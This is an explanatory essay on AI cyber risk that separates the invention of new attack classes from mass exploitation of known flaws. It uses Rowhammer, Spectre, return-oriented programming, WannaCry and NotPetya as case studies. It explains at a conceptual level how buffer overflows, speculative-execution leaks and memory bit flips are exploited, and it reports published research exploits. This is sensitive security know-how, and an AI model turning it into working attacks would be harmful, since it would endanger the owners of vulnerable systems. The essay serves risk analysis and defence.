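# New attack classes and mass exploitation of known ones in AI cyber risk

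## What an attack class is, and how the two worries differ

Attacking and defending computers both largely involve reading software, finding mistakes in it and working out what those mistakes allow. AI systems can do a growing share of this work, which raises two different worries. One is that an AI system more capable than any human hacker will invent kinds of attack that nobody has foreseen. The other is that AI will find and exploit ordinary programming mistakes, of kinds that textbooks have described for decades, faster than anyone can repair them. Evidence for one worry is often poor evidence for the other.

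### Flaws, exploits and fixes

An office printer might store the name of each document it receives. Suppose the programmer reserved 64 characters of memory for the name but forgot to check that the name fits. If someone sends a document with a 200-character name, the printer writes the first 64 characters in the reserved memory and the other 136 over the memory next to it. Programmers call the reserved memory a buffer and this error a buffer overflow, which is one form of memory corruption. Often the printer just crashes. But the overwritten memory may hold the address of the instruction the program should return to after handling the name. In that case, the sender can use the extra characters to replace the address and control what the printer does next.

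The missing length check is a flaw, or vulnerability, which is a specific mistake in a specific product that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method or program that turns the flaw into unauthorised access or damage. Finding the flaw does not guarantee an exploit. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) splits the attacker's job into two tasks: diverting the program from its normal course, and then making it do something the attacker chooses. The traditional overflow attack diverts the program by overwriting the return address, and makes it do what the attacker wants by inserting new instructions as data.

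The printer's maker can add the length check, which fixes only this flaw. Designers of processors and operating systems can add a mitigation, a general defence that makes a class of flaws harder to exploit without fixing each one. One well-known mitigation is a rule that no region of memory may be both writable and executable. Under this rule, the long name still overflows its buffer, but the printer will no longer run instructions that arrived as data.

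A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so the missing check is a zero-day until the printer's maker learns of it. Once the flaw is public and has a fix, it becomes an N-day, and it stays dangerous on every printer whose owner has not installed the fix. Definitions vary. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025, counts any flaw exploited before a patch was publicly available. Google (2023) also described cases on Android phones in which a component's supplier had released a fix but the phone manufacturer had not yet passed it on. In such cases, a publicly known flaw works as well for an attacker as a zero-day, because the phone's owner has nothing to install.

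### Attack classes and the catalogue of weaknesses

An attack class is a family of attacks that break the same security assumption in the same general way. Buffer overflows, which have been found in a great many products, break the assumption that data will stay in the space set aside for it. SQL injection, also an old class, breaks the assumption that a database will treat what a visitor types into a web form as text and not as a command. A class counts as known once somebody has described and catalogued it, even if particular flaws of that kind are still undiscovered. A new attack class breaks an assumption that defenders did not know they were relying on.

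The nearest thing to an official list of attack classes is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE runs with contributors from industry and universities. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability as an exploitable flaw that results from a weakness. A CWE number identifies a type of weakness, while a number from a separate list, CVE, identifies a specific vulnerability in a specific product, according to *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF. The printer's missing check would get its own CVE number but fall under a CWE entry that has existed for years. The CWE classifies mistakes rather than attacks, so it only approximates a list of attack classes, though usually well.

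MITRE's catalogue also sorts weaknesses into four levels of abstraction: pillar, class, base and variant. ("Class" in this sense is just one of the levels.) At the variant level, the printer has a stack-based buffer overflow, named after the region of memory where it happens. One level up, it has an out-of-bounds write. GCVE's *Out-of-bounds Write*, a database record of the entry, describes this as writing past either end of the intended buffer. The parent of that entry covers every operation outside a buffer's bounds, including reads. So whether a printer that writes too far and a scanner that reads too far have the same kind of weakness depends on the level.

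The level at which classes are defined changes the statistics. MITRE ranks the most dangerous software weaknesses each year. Until 2024, its analysts first sorted every flaw into a simplified set of 130 types, a step they then dropped, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025). In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), out-of-bounds write ranks fifth, "classic" buffer overflow eleventh, stack-based overflow fourteenth and heap-based overflow sixteenth. Three of those four had no rank the year before, although none was a new type of flaw. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the entry for mishandled privileges counted 219 flaws under the new method and would have counted 633 if it had included narrower types of the same weakness.

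Attacks can be divided much more finely. In path traversal, an attacker requests a file outside the folder to which access should be limited, and MITRE has separate entries for attempts that use three dots and attempts that use four. The catalogue also keeps growing. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, 16 of them new. These 16 are not all new attack classes. One concerns hardware designs that behave differently in simulation than in the finished circuit, and a working group wrote it to close a gap in the catalogue's coverage. The same release introduced a formal "Overlaps" relationship for entries that cover some of the same weaknesses.

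Anyone can therefore call an attack new by dividing the categories finely enough, or call nearly any attack old by using only the pillars, the broadest categories. A better test than the catalogue number is whether defenders knew they were relying on the assumption that the attack broke. If they knew, they had a chance to check it.

### Four degrees of novelty

The least novel thing an attacker can bring is a new flaw of a known class, such as the same missing length check in another maker's scanner. Calling a flaw a "zero-day" implies no more novelty than this, because the term describes who knows about the flaw, not what kind it is.

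*A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022), a report from Google's zero-day research team, Project Zero, covers 58 zero-days that attackers used that year. Of these, 39 (67 per cent) were memory corruption flaws. The largest group, 17, were use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Stone considered only two of the 58 novel. Stone's explanation is that attackers did not need new bug classes or methods because the old ones still worked. For 2025, Charrier and colleagues counted 90 exploited zero-days. Memory corruption had fallen to roughly 35 per cent, but much of the rest was just as familiar, including injected commands and missing authorisation checks. Both counts cover only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed, so they could undercount the most unusual ones.

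An attacker can also combine known steps into a new chain. Someone who controls the office printer may need a second flaw to gain an administrator's rights and a third to reach the file server. Each flaw might look minor on its own. MITRE has a term for the simplest version, in which one weakness creates the conditions for another. For example, a number that grows too large to store can make a program miscalculate how much memory to set aside, which can lead to a buffer overflow. Charrier and colleagues report that several attacks on phones in 2025 chained three or more flaws. They attribute the longer chains to better mitigations, which had closed the simpler routes.

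A new technique for exploiting a known weakness is more novel still, and the standard example is return-oriented programming. By the mid-2000s, the ban on running injected code was spreading. Intel and AMD had built support for it into their processors, and Windows and OpenBSD used it. Attackers responded by reusing code that the program already contained, usually whole functions from the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads. Defenders knew about this but thought it tolerable because an attacker could only call one function after another, without the branching that a full program needs, and because maintainers could remove the most dangerous functions from the library.

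Shacham showed that neither reason holds. The new technique strings together fragments of existing code, often two or three instructions long, each ending in the instruction that sends the processor to a stored return address. An attacker who controls the stored addresses controls the order in which the fragments run, and with enough fragments can perform any computation. Removing functions from the library does not prevent the attack, because it never calls one.

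Fragments are plentiful because instructions in Intel's x86 machine code vary in length and have no gaps between them. Shacham compares the code to English printed without spaces. A reader who starts at the wrong letter finds "dress" inside "address", and "head" in the middle of "the address". In the same way, a processor that starts reading one byte late finds valid instructions that no programmer wrote. Shacham's search of one version of the library turned up thousands of usable sequences. The problem is not confined to x86, even though processors whose instructions all have the same length offer no such unintended fragments. *Return-Oriented Programming*, the later full paper, also covers the very different SPARC architecture and calls the technique a general threat to systems that rely on the ban.

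The printer's flaw is still the missing length check, and a printer with the check in place can't be attacked with return-oriented programming through that route. The technique made the mitigation less effective. Defenders knew they were relying on existing code being of little use to an attacker, and they had considered the point and got it wrong. That counts against calling this a new attack class, although one could argue that it is one because an assumption failed. The same pattern appears in FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones that accounted for both of the zero-days that Stone found novel. One of them began with a classic integer overflow, a number too big for its allotted space, in the code that reads images inside PDF files. Stone's colleagues Samuel Groß and Ian Beer described the exploit built on that flaw as among the most technically sophisticated they had seen.

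The highest degree of novelty is a new class. Spectre, published in 2018, broke the assumption that work a processor begins and then discards leaves no trace that another program can read. Software with every length check in place could still leak secrets. When a class is new, defenders have no known pattern to search for, and mitigations designed for older classes help only by luck.

### The two worries as separate axes

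The worry about invention is that an AI system will discover an attack class that breaks an assumption nobody knew they were making, and that someone (or the system itself) will use it before defenders understand what is happening. The worry about scale is scaled exploitation, in which AI finds and uses many flaws of known classes, or one such flaw on many systems, so quickly and cheaply that defenders can't keep up with repairs. In this case, unlike the first, defenders may know exactly what to do but lack the time and staff to do it.

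Novelty and scale vary independently, as an example of each combination shows.

| | Few targets | Many targets |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | Stone describes a 2021 buffer overflow in Internet Explorer's engine that attackers delivered to their targets in Office documents | NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017 through an ordinary bug with a fix already available |
| New class | Spectre, as its discoverers demonstrated it in the laboratory | Hypothetical: a self-spreading program that enters most of the world's phones through a processor fault nobody suspected |

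Scale here means the number of systems that attackers break into. Spectre exposed a large part of the world's processors but still belongs on the left, because an exposed system doesn't count until attackers break into it. Once researchers publish a new class, it moves up into the row of known classes, and whether it then does widespread damage becomes a question about scale.

### An early statement of the distinction

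A version of this distinction is older than today's chatbots. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) predicted that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and alter the typical character of attacks.

Their argument for expansion rests on the cost of labour. Spear phishing, which means writing a deceptive message to suit one particular victim, takes skilled labour because the attacker has to choose a target, study the target's contacts and write something plausible. If that labour is automated, more people can attempt it, at a higher rate, against victims who were not previously worth the trouble. New threats, in their account, may arise because AI can do things that people cannot, such as steering every drone in a swarm, or because it has weaknesses that people lack, as when a few altered pixels make a self-driving car misread a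 stop sign. The change in character follows from a trade-off that attackers have always faced between how many people an attack reaches and how well it works on each. If AI eases the trade-off, attacks that are both effective and widespread should become more common. Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks to become more finely targeted, harder to trace and more often aimed at AI systems themselves.

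Expansion closely matches the worry about scale, but the "new threats" that Brundage and colleagues describe cover much more than new attack classes. The altered stop sign is a new attack class, or nearly one, because it breaks the assumption that a machine will see what a person sees. Convincingly imitating someone's voice is an old type of fraud carried out with a better tool. Their summary also counts automated hacking of existing software vulnerabilities among its "novel attacks", although this is exploitation at scale.

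Later writers have kept both parts of the idea but have not always distinguished them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) does so clearly, stating that AI can change the risks of misuse "in *kind* and in *degree*". Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, define the marginal risk of AI as "novel cyber threats either introduced or amplified" by it. Under that definition, an old threat can count as novel because AI has amplified it.

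### What counts as catastrophic

A catastrophic cyberattack, as the term is used here, does far more harm than any past cyber incident. The main example is the loss of essential services, such as electricity, water, hospitals or payments, across one or more countries at once for weeks. Large financial losses alone do not qualify.

A scenario in Brundage and colleagues shows how high that bar is. Criminals adopt AI-assisted tools for finding bugs and release ransomware called WannaLaugh, which they keep supplying with dozens of new exploits. Fully patched systems mostly resist, but older phones, laptops and household devices do not. It infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people each pay €300 to get theirs back, a total of several billion euros. The countermeasures disable millions more devices, and heating and lighting fail in places around the world. This would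 be a very serious incident but not a catastrophe as defined above, because the infrastructure failures affect only systems described as "non critical".

To get from there to a catastrophe, an attacker would have to reach many essential services together and keep them from recovering. A new attack class might make that easier, but so might a shared flaw, meaning a flaw in a component so widely used that many systems can fail at once. Shared flaws can be ordinary. Stone describes a mistake in audio-processing code that attackers exploited in Google's Chrome browser in 2021 and that was also present in the engine of Apple's Safari.

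## Rowhammer and Spectre: new attack classes found by human researchers

Rowhammer, published in 2014, and Spectre, published in 2018, are among the clearest examples of new attack classes, and human researchers discovered both. Both exploit the behaviour of hardware, so they work even against software without bugs, and each exposed a large share of the world's computers. There is hardly any evidence that anyone has used either one against a real victim, but how reassuring that is depends on why there is so little.

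### How Rowhammer changes memory

A computer's main memory, known as DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the computer recharges every row, usually every 64 milliseconds. To read from a row, the memory chip has to open the whole row, which slightly disturbs the rows next to it. This is normally harmless, but if a program makes the chip open and close one row rapidly and repeatedly, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge before the next recharge to turn a 1 into a 0, or a 0 into a 1. The program has then changed data it never wrote to, which may belong to another program or the operating system.

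*RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016) summarises the first academic study of the effect, which the same researchers had published in 2014. They tested 129 memory modules, made by three manufacturers between 2008 and 2014, on a rig that let them control each command the memory received. They filled a module with a known pattern, opened one row repeatedly, as fast as possible, for a full recharge interval, and read the whole module back to look for changes. They then repeated the test for each remaining row. Errors appeared in 110 of the 129 modules. The oldest module with errors dated from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 had them. A two-gigabyte module could have up to ten million errors.

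Outside the rig, a short program with no special privileges flipped 59 bits on a computer with an AMD processor and between about 16,000 and 23,000 on each of three with Intel processors. A control program that kept reading from a single address, and so left the row open, flipped none. Kim and colleagues concluded that opening and closing the row caused the damage, not the reading itself. They also found that more than 70 per cent of the faulty cells failed in all ten repeated tests, so an attacker can find out in advance which bits will flip.

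Kim and colleagues predicted that someone could turn the effect into an attack that takes over a computer, but they did not build one. Seaborn and Dullien (2015), writing for Google's Project Zero, built two. One escaped from Native Client, a Google system that inspected untrusted code and ran it only if every instruction was safe. A flipped bit could turn a safe instruction into an unsafe one after the inspection. The other started as an ordinary Linux program and gained control of the whole machine. Operating systems keep tables that record which parts of memory each program may use. The program flipped a bit in one of these tables so that it could rewrite its own entries and access all of the computer's memory. Seaborn and Dullien saw bit flips on 15 of the 29 laptops they tested, but warned that the sample was too small to be representative.

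Rowhammer breaks the assumption that memory changes only when something writes to it. Seaborn and Dullien point out that many layers of software security depend on this assumption. A programmer can't fix the problem by checking the code more carefully, and even a mathematical proof that a program is correct offers no protection if the proof assumes correct hardware.

Rowhammer, a favourite example in arguments about what a superintelligence might invent, built on earlier findings. The fault had been known since at least 2012, according to SecurityWeek's *“Rowhammer” Flaw in DRAM Allows Privilege Escalation*, and a new memory standard included countermeasures without naming Rowhammer. Seaborn and Dullien suspect that manufacturers saw only a reliability problem. Security researchers had known since a 2003 paper that random bit flips could let a program break out of its restrictions. But nobody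 had publicly worked out that a program could cause the flips itself, in places it could predict.

### How Spectre reads secrets

A program's next step may depend on a value in main memory, which can take several hundred clock cycles to fetch. While it waits, a modern processor guesses which way the program will go, based on what happened before, and works ahead. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results and returns to its saved state. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) explains that designers assumed wrong guesses had no consequences for security because the program still produced the right answers.

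While working ahead, though, the processor may copy data into its cache, a small and very fast memory, and the copy stays there when the processor discards the results of a wrong guess.

Suppose a program holds a list of 16 items and returns any item on request, after checking that the requested number is between 1 and 16. An attacker first makes many valid requests, so that the processor will predict that the next one is valid too. The attacker then asks for an item far past the end of the list, where the program keeps a password. If the processor is still waiting for the length of the list, it predicts that the check will succeed and reads the first letter of the password. The program's next instruction reads a memory location that depends on that letter, with one location for A and another for B. Then the length arrives, the check fails and the processor discards the results. The attacker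 never receives the letter, but the location that corresponds to it is now in the cache and responds faster than the others, so the attacker can identify the letter by timing them. Repeating this reveals the rest of the password.

The program in this example has a correct length check, unlike the office printer with the buffer overflow, which was open to attack because its programmer had left the check out. *Meltdown and Spectre*, the website where the discoverers announced their findings, describes the victims as "error-free programs, which follow best practices". Safety checks can even make a program more vulnerable, because each one gives the processor another chance to guess wrong.

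Kocher and colleagues write that security software assumes the processor "will faithfully execute software, including its safety checks". Spectre breaks this assumption and lets an attacker read memory, but not change it. Reading memory was still enough to undermine the barriers between programs on one computer, between customers in a data centre, and between a website and the browser that displays it. Kocher and colleagues wrote code in JavaScript, the language used to program web pages, that could read data from the memory of the browser running it.

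Spectre also built on earlier techniques. Researchers had been stealing cryptographic keys by timing cache accesses since the mid-2000s. One variant of Spectre borrows from return-oriented programming, as the attacker steers the processor's speculative execution towards a useful fragment of the victim's own code. Unlike return-oriented programming, Spectre doesn't need a flaw such as a buffer overflow to get started.

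Kocher and colleagues confirmed Spectre on Intel and AMD processors and on ARM-based phone processors, and they wrote that billions of devices contained vulnerable processors. Meltdown, a related attack published at the same time, let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory and potentially affected nearly every Intel processor made since 1995.

### Fixes and the attacks that defeated them

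Operating system makers could stop Meltdown with a software patch, but Spectre was much harder to stop. Google said that it had warned the affected companies on 1 June 2017, seven months before publication, yet Kocher and colleagues still described the available countermeasures as stop-gaps and argued that a proper solution required new processor designs. Programmers could in principle stop the processor from working ahead by inserting an instruction at every branch, but this would severely slow down their software.

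Manufacturers therefore chose narrower defences, and researchers kept finding ways around them. Trujillo and Yan trace one such sequence in *TONTOU*. An early defence, retpoline, rerouted the most dangerous jumps in a program through a different type of instruction. An attack called Retbleed showed that the processor could guess wrongly with that instruction too. AMD responded with a new defence, then replaced it after an attack called Inception defeated it. In August 2026 Trujillo and Yan defeated the replacement.

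Their attack exploits the gap between a defence cleaning the processor's record of past behaviour and the processor next using that record. In AMD's case the gap is only two instructions wide, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. Trujillo and Yan timed an interrupt, a routine pause in which the processor handles something else, to fall within that gap. Blocking interrupts during the gap would probably slow the processor too much to be practical. AMD released a patch that works differently. Intel, whose processors also made wrong predictions under the attack, told the researchers that it did not consider a further fix necessary. Arm said that it does not actively protect against this kind of leak.

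Other variants appeared in 2025 and 2026. *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) describes how an attacker can get past the defences built into six generations of Intel processors, because the processor updates its predictions slightly too late. VMScape (abstract reprinted in Semiconductor Engineering, 2025) lets someone who rents a virtual machine read secrets from the software that runs it, including disk encryption keys. All of AMD's Zen processors have the weakness it exploits (Openwall, 2025), but the fix slows them only slightly in common situations. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) attacked the live systems of Cloudflare, an internet company that runs programs from thousands of customers side by side. They stole a login token from their own test account.

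The speeds at which these attacks read memory differ greatly. The last column of the table follows from the reported rate by simple division.

| Attack | Memory that it reads | Reported rate | Time to read one gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Branch Privilege Injection* | Linux operating system on Intel processors | 5.6 kilobytes per second | 2 days |
| VMScape (Semiconductor Engineering) | Software that runs a virtual machine, on AMD Zen 4 | 32 bytes per second | 1 year |
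| Trujillo and Yan | Linux operating system on AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes per second | 6 years |
| Schwarzl and colleagues | Another customer's program at Cloudflare | 12 bits per second | 21 years |

These rates are too slow for copying a company's files. But a typical encryption key is only 32 bytes, and even the slowest attack in the table could read one in under half a minute if the attacker knew where it was. Finding the data takes longer. Trujillo and Yan's exploit took 18 minutes to locate the file that holds a Linux system's scrambled passwords, and it succeeded in five out of ten attempts.

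In 2014 Kim and colleagues proposed a defence against Rowhammer: each time the computer closes a row of memory, it should have a small random chance of recharging a neighbouring row. In their simulations this slowed programs by 0.2 per cent on average. Memory manufacturers instead introduced a defence that tracks the most frequently accessed rows and recharges their neighbours. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers learned to evade it by also accessing decoy rows.

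In 2025, eleven years after the original Rowhammer study, researchers from Google and the university ETH Zurich demonstrated Phoenix, the first Rowhammer exploit to gain full control of a standard desktop computer with DDR5, the latest generation of memory. It worked on all 15 of the modules they tested from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM manufacturer, and took as little as 109 seconds, according to Particle News. Recharging the memory three times as often stopped the attack but made the computer about 8.4 per cent slower. A more robust defence would count how often each row opens. The industry has approved a standard for this, but Google acknowledges in *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* that the DDR5 systems then in use did not support it.

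Rowhammer has also spread to graphics processors, which have their own type of memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first such attack, which flipped about 16 bits per gigabyte on an NVIDIA card, enough to make an AI model on the card less accurate. NVIDIA recommended switching on error correction, which repairs any single wrong bit in a small block of memory. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) hammered the important rows harder than the decoys. They flipped more than 114,000 bits per gigabyte on the same model of card and up to 377,000 on another. At those rates, two or three bits in one block sometimes flip together, which error correction can't repair. Lin and colleagues gained full control of a computer even with error correction on. They reported the attack to NVIDIA in April 2026, and the company asked them to keep the work secret until late August.

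### The record of harm

Soon after Spectre and Meltdown were published, the testing organisation AV-Test collected almost 140 files that appeared to use them. Grooten (2018), in *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre*, looked some of them up and found names like "MeltdownTest.exe". Criminals usually disguise their code, but the creators of these files had not tried to. Most of the files seemed to be experiments by researchers. Antivirus companies told Kerner, a journalist at the technology site eWEEK, much the same.

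Later statements also report no known exploitation, although each covers only one attack or a few related ones. Cloudflare found no indicators that anyone had exploited the weakness in its service. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) states that the company has not observed a complete real-world attack of that kind on its processors. OffSeq's *Three Rowhammer attacks targeting GDDR6*, a summary of research on graphics processors, lists no known use by attackers.

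The public record contains no confirmed case of criminals or states causing significant damage with Rowhammer or Spectre. The known burdens come from defending against them: years of engineering work, slower computers and repeated patching. This is little harm for attacks that affected billions of devices, so the number of exposed systems is evidently a poor guide to how much damage a new attack class will do.

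### Why the harm was small

New attack classes can do more harm than Rowhammer and Spectre have. Memory corruption was once a new class, and attackers still use it decades later. The reasons Rowhammer and Spectre did less harm matter more than the outcome, because only some of those reasons would still hold for a superhuman attacker.

Researchers found both classes, warned the manufacturers and published their findings, which gave defenders a head start. But the public record is biased because it would omit any class that an intelligence agency discovered and kept secret. Such a discovery is plausible, since three teams found Meltdown independently and two people found Spectre independently. If a superhuman attacker discovered a class first, defenders would lose that head start and have no patch ready. If the fault lay in the hardware, they might wait years for a complete patch. However,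 defenders with an equally capable AI system could search for the same faults and might find them first.

The attacks are also difficult to carry out. Details vary from one processor or memory module to the next, and manufacturers don't document many of them. Google's researchers write that a Rowhammer attacker needs an in-depth understanding of the particular memory system. Some Rowhammer attacks flip bits at random and may crash the computer before they achieve anything, according to *Half Spectre, Full Exploit*, a paper on combining the two classes. A superhuman attacker would find it far easier to study each type of hardware.

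AI might also overcome obstacles that look physical. Cloudflare's earlier defence relied on Spectre being too slow to steal anything useful within 30 seconds, until Schwarzl and colleagues made the attack 360 times faster. NVIDIA's advice to rely on error correction made sense when attacks flipped fewer than a thousand bits per gigabyte, but Lin and colleagues overturned it with better hammering patterns. Both improvements came from better methods on existing hardware, which suggests that defenders had mistaken the limits of attackers' skill for limits of the machines.

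Attackers using Spectre or Rowhammer would still face limits. In practice, their code has to run on the same machine as the victim's, whether through a web page, a rented server or an earlier break-in. Spectre reveals data but can't alter or destroy it, so disrupting a power grid would take further steps, such as logging in with a stolen password. Greater intelligence might make those steps easier, but they would still be necessary. Another new attack class might not have these limits, and one that let an attacker take over computers directly across the internet would be far more dangerous.

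The record may be incomplete because some attacks could have stayed secret. *Meltdown and Spectre* says that exploitation leaves no traces in ordinary log files, and when asked whether anyone has abused the attacks, it answers "We don't know." Rowhammer may leave more evidence, because memory with error correction reports some of the flipped bits. In *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks*, Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues (2026) propose using these reports to detect attacks, since prevention often lags behind. A spy could have used either class to steal a few encryption keys without anyone noticing, and a superhuman spy would be even harder to catch. But nobody could hide weeks without electricity or hospital care. The record is therefore weak evidence about quiet theft, but much stronger evidence that no one has used these classes for mass destruction.

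Finally, attackers had easier options. Grooten argued in 2018 that reading memory is unattractive to most criminals because it doesn't let them run their own code or reach the stored files they want. Grooten considered an upcoming patch for Flash Player, a browser add-on, more urgent than the Spectre patches because attackers were already using the flaw it fixed. Similarly, Stone attributed the scarcity of novel methods among the zero-days of 2021 to the fact that the old ones still worked. This reason would still apply to a superhuman attacker and might be stronger, since the skill needed to discover a new class would also make ordinary flaws easier to find. New classes would become relatively more attractive only if defenders used AI to fix ordinary flaws so thoroughly that few were left to exploit.

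## WannaCry and NotPetya: one ordinary bug spreading worldwide

In May and June 2017, two worms called WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world and caused billions of dollars of damage. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. Both worms used EternalBlue, an exploit for a buffer overflow in Windows. Programmers had understood buffer overflows for decades, but these two worms did far more known harm than Rowhammer and Spectre.

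### The flaw and its patch

Windows has a built-in service for sharing files and printers across a network. According to Check Point Research, EternalBlue exploits several mistakes in that service, one of which leads to a buffer overflow. The service runs in the core of the operating system, so an attacker who exploits the flaw controls the whole computer. The attacker doesn't need a password, and nobody at the computer has to open a file or click a link.

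Worms had used buffer overflows before, including the first major internet worm in 1988 and Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web server software in 2001. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, puts the EternalBlue flaw in a broader category, "improper input validation", in a record that GCVE reproduces. That category covers programs that don't properly check the data they receive. Under either classification, defenders already knew they were relying on programs to check that data.

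The EternalBlue exploit came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a hacker group called the Shadow Brokers leaked it on 14 April 2017 (Kulkarni, Patil and colleagues, 2018, *EternalBlue*). Microsoft had already fixed the flaw it uses on 14 March, so the flaw was an N-day when WannaCry appeared on 12 May, 59 days after the patch, and when NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after it. The NSA is one of the few organisations that might be able to discover new attack classes and keep them secret, yet it also considered an old class worth exploiting.

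### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts the files on a computer and demands payment to unlock them. It also searched the local network and the internet for other computers with the same flaw and infected them. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises British public spending, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Kulkarni and colleagues give the number of countries as 150.

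The National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services, but locked devices at only 34 of them. Many of the others had shut down their systems as a precaution, or relied on data from a trust that had shut down. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Some hospital staff went back to pen and paper, and five trusts sent emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England estimated that the NHS cancelled about 19,000 appointments. At least 139 patients had an urgent appointment for suspected cancer cancelled.

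Trusts could have prevented the infections. NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, had asked them to install the patch on 17 March and again on 28 April. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. A minority ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped patching, and some of these were part of medical equipment, such as MRI scanners, that the trusts couldn't update themselves. Even an unpatched trust could have kept WannaCry out with better settings on the firewalls between its network and the internet. NHS Digital had assessed security at 88 trusts before the attack and none passed, but it had no power to make trusts act.

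Mitigations also helped. Microsoft states that Windows 10, then its newest version, was not at risk from WannaCry, partly because general defences against memory corruption made the system much harder to exploit. Microsoft had an interest in persuading customers to upgrade, but its explanation is plausible because designers had spent years building defences against this class of bug.

A security researcher stopped the outbreak on its first evening by registering a web address that had no owner. Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to contact that address and shut itself down if it got an answer. Of the 34 trusts with locked devices, 29 were in the north of England or in the Midlands and East region. NHS England believes this is because WannaCry reached those areas earlier in the day.

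The cost of WannaCry is uncertain. The NHS had not calculated its losses when the National Audit Office reported. Tom Bossert, then President Trump's homeland security adviser, wrote only that the attack had "cost billions" worldwide, and he blamed North Korea (Fortune, 2017).

### NotPetya

NotPetya started in Ukraine. Microsoft (2017) found evidence that at least a few of the infections began with the automatic updater of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program. A company that installed updates promptly would have been safe from WannaCry, but in these infections the malware arrived through an update.

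Once it was on a company's network, NotPetya collected passwords and active login sessions from the infected computer. It used them to log in to other computers and copied itself there with ordinary Windows administration tools. People often log in with administrator accounts, so credentials from a single infected computer could work on many others. NotPetya could also use EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit. Microsoft had fixed the flaws behind both in the same update. NotPetya tried these exploits only if its other methods had failed, according to another analysis by Microsoft.

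A stolen password works on patched and unpatched computers alike. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Petya?* (2017) notes that malware had spread in such ways for years without needing any vulnerability. *Why NotPetya Kept Me Awake (& You Should Worry Too)* (2017), a blog post, argues that news coverage of EternalBlue distracted from these other methods, since patching Windows is often a fairly simple fix. This is a fair objection to treating NotPetya as the story of a single bug. WannaCry fits that description well, but NotPetya combined a chain of familiar steps that included EternalBlue.

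Microsoft recorded more than 12,500 machines affected by NotPetya in Ukraine and infections in 64 other countries. Its data put the worldwide total at fewer than 20,000, about a tenth of WannaCry's, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*. That total is probably too low, since the shipping company Maersk alone replaced tens of thousands of computers, according to Fortune (2018), and put the bill at up to $300 million. Microsoft may have missed computers that didn't report to it, or that NotPetya disabled before they could. Maersk may also have replaced some machines that NotPetya never infected.

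The other victims included the advertising group WPP, the food company Mondelez, the drugmaker Merck and the delivery company FedEx, according to CNN (2018). NotPetya infected the Ukrainian operations of TNT, a FedEx subsidiary, and spread from Ukraine through the rest of TNT's network, according to a FedEx statement quoted in ITPro's *NotPetya ransomware*.

In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and said it had caused billions of dollars in damage. The security company ESET located 80 per cent of the damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Several of the largest known losses fell on companies based elsewhere, so ESET may have been counting infections rather than money.

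NotPetya infected fewer computers than WannaCry, but the White House considered it the costlier attack, partly because of what it was designed to do. It displayed a ransom demand but was meant to wipe the computers it infected, as Defense Daily's *White House Blames Russian Military For NotPetya Global Cyber Attack* reported. It also took over whole company networks, so a victim could lose nearly everything at once.

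NotPetya stopped spreading without a kill switch. Microsoft sent out antivirus updates soon after the outbreak began, but the attack probably also ran out of victims, because it mainly searched the networks it had already entered, whereas WannaCry searched the whole internet. NotPetya could therefore do enormous damage to a company with an office in Ukraine and never reach a similar company without one.

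### How fast a worm can spread

Weaver (2017) wrote in *Thoughts on the NotPetya Ransomware Attack* that a worm "can do its damage faster than humans can react". Fifteen years earlier, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) had explained why in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, with a simple model based on Code Red, a worm that infected web servers by trying internet addresses at random.

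Let *i* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected so far, and let *K* be the number of new victims that one infected machine finds per hour at the start, when nearly every vulnerable machine is still uninfected. As the worm spreads, more and more of the machines it finds already have it. Each infected machine then gains only *K*·(1−*i*) new victims per hour. Multiplying this by the share of machines that are doing the searching gives the growth rate of the infected share:

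di/dt = K·i·(1−i)

Biologists use the same equation for epidemics. At first *i* is tiny, so 1−*i* is close to 1 and the infection grows exponentially. Later, growth slows because few uninfected machines remain. Solving the equation shows that the ratio of infected to uninfected machines, *i*/(1−*i*), grows by a factor of e^(K·t) over *t* hours.

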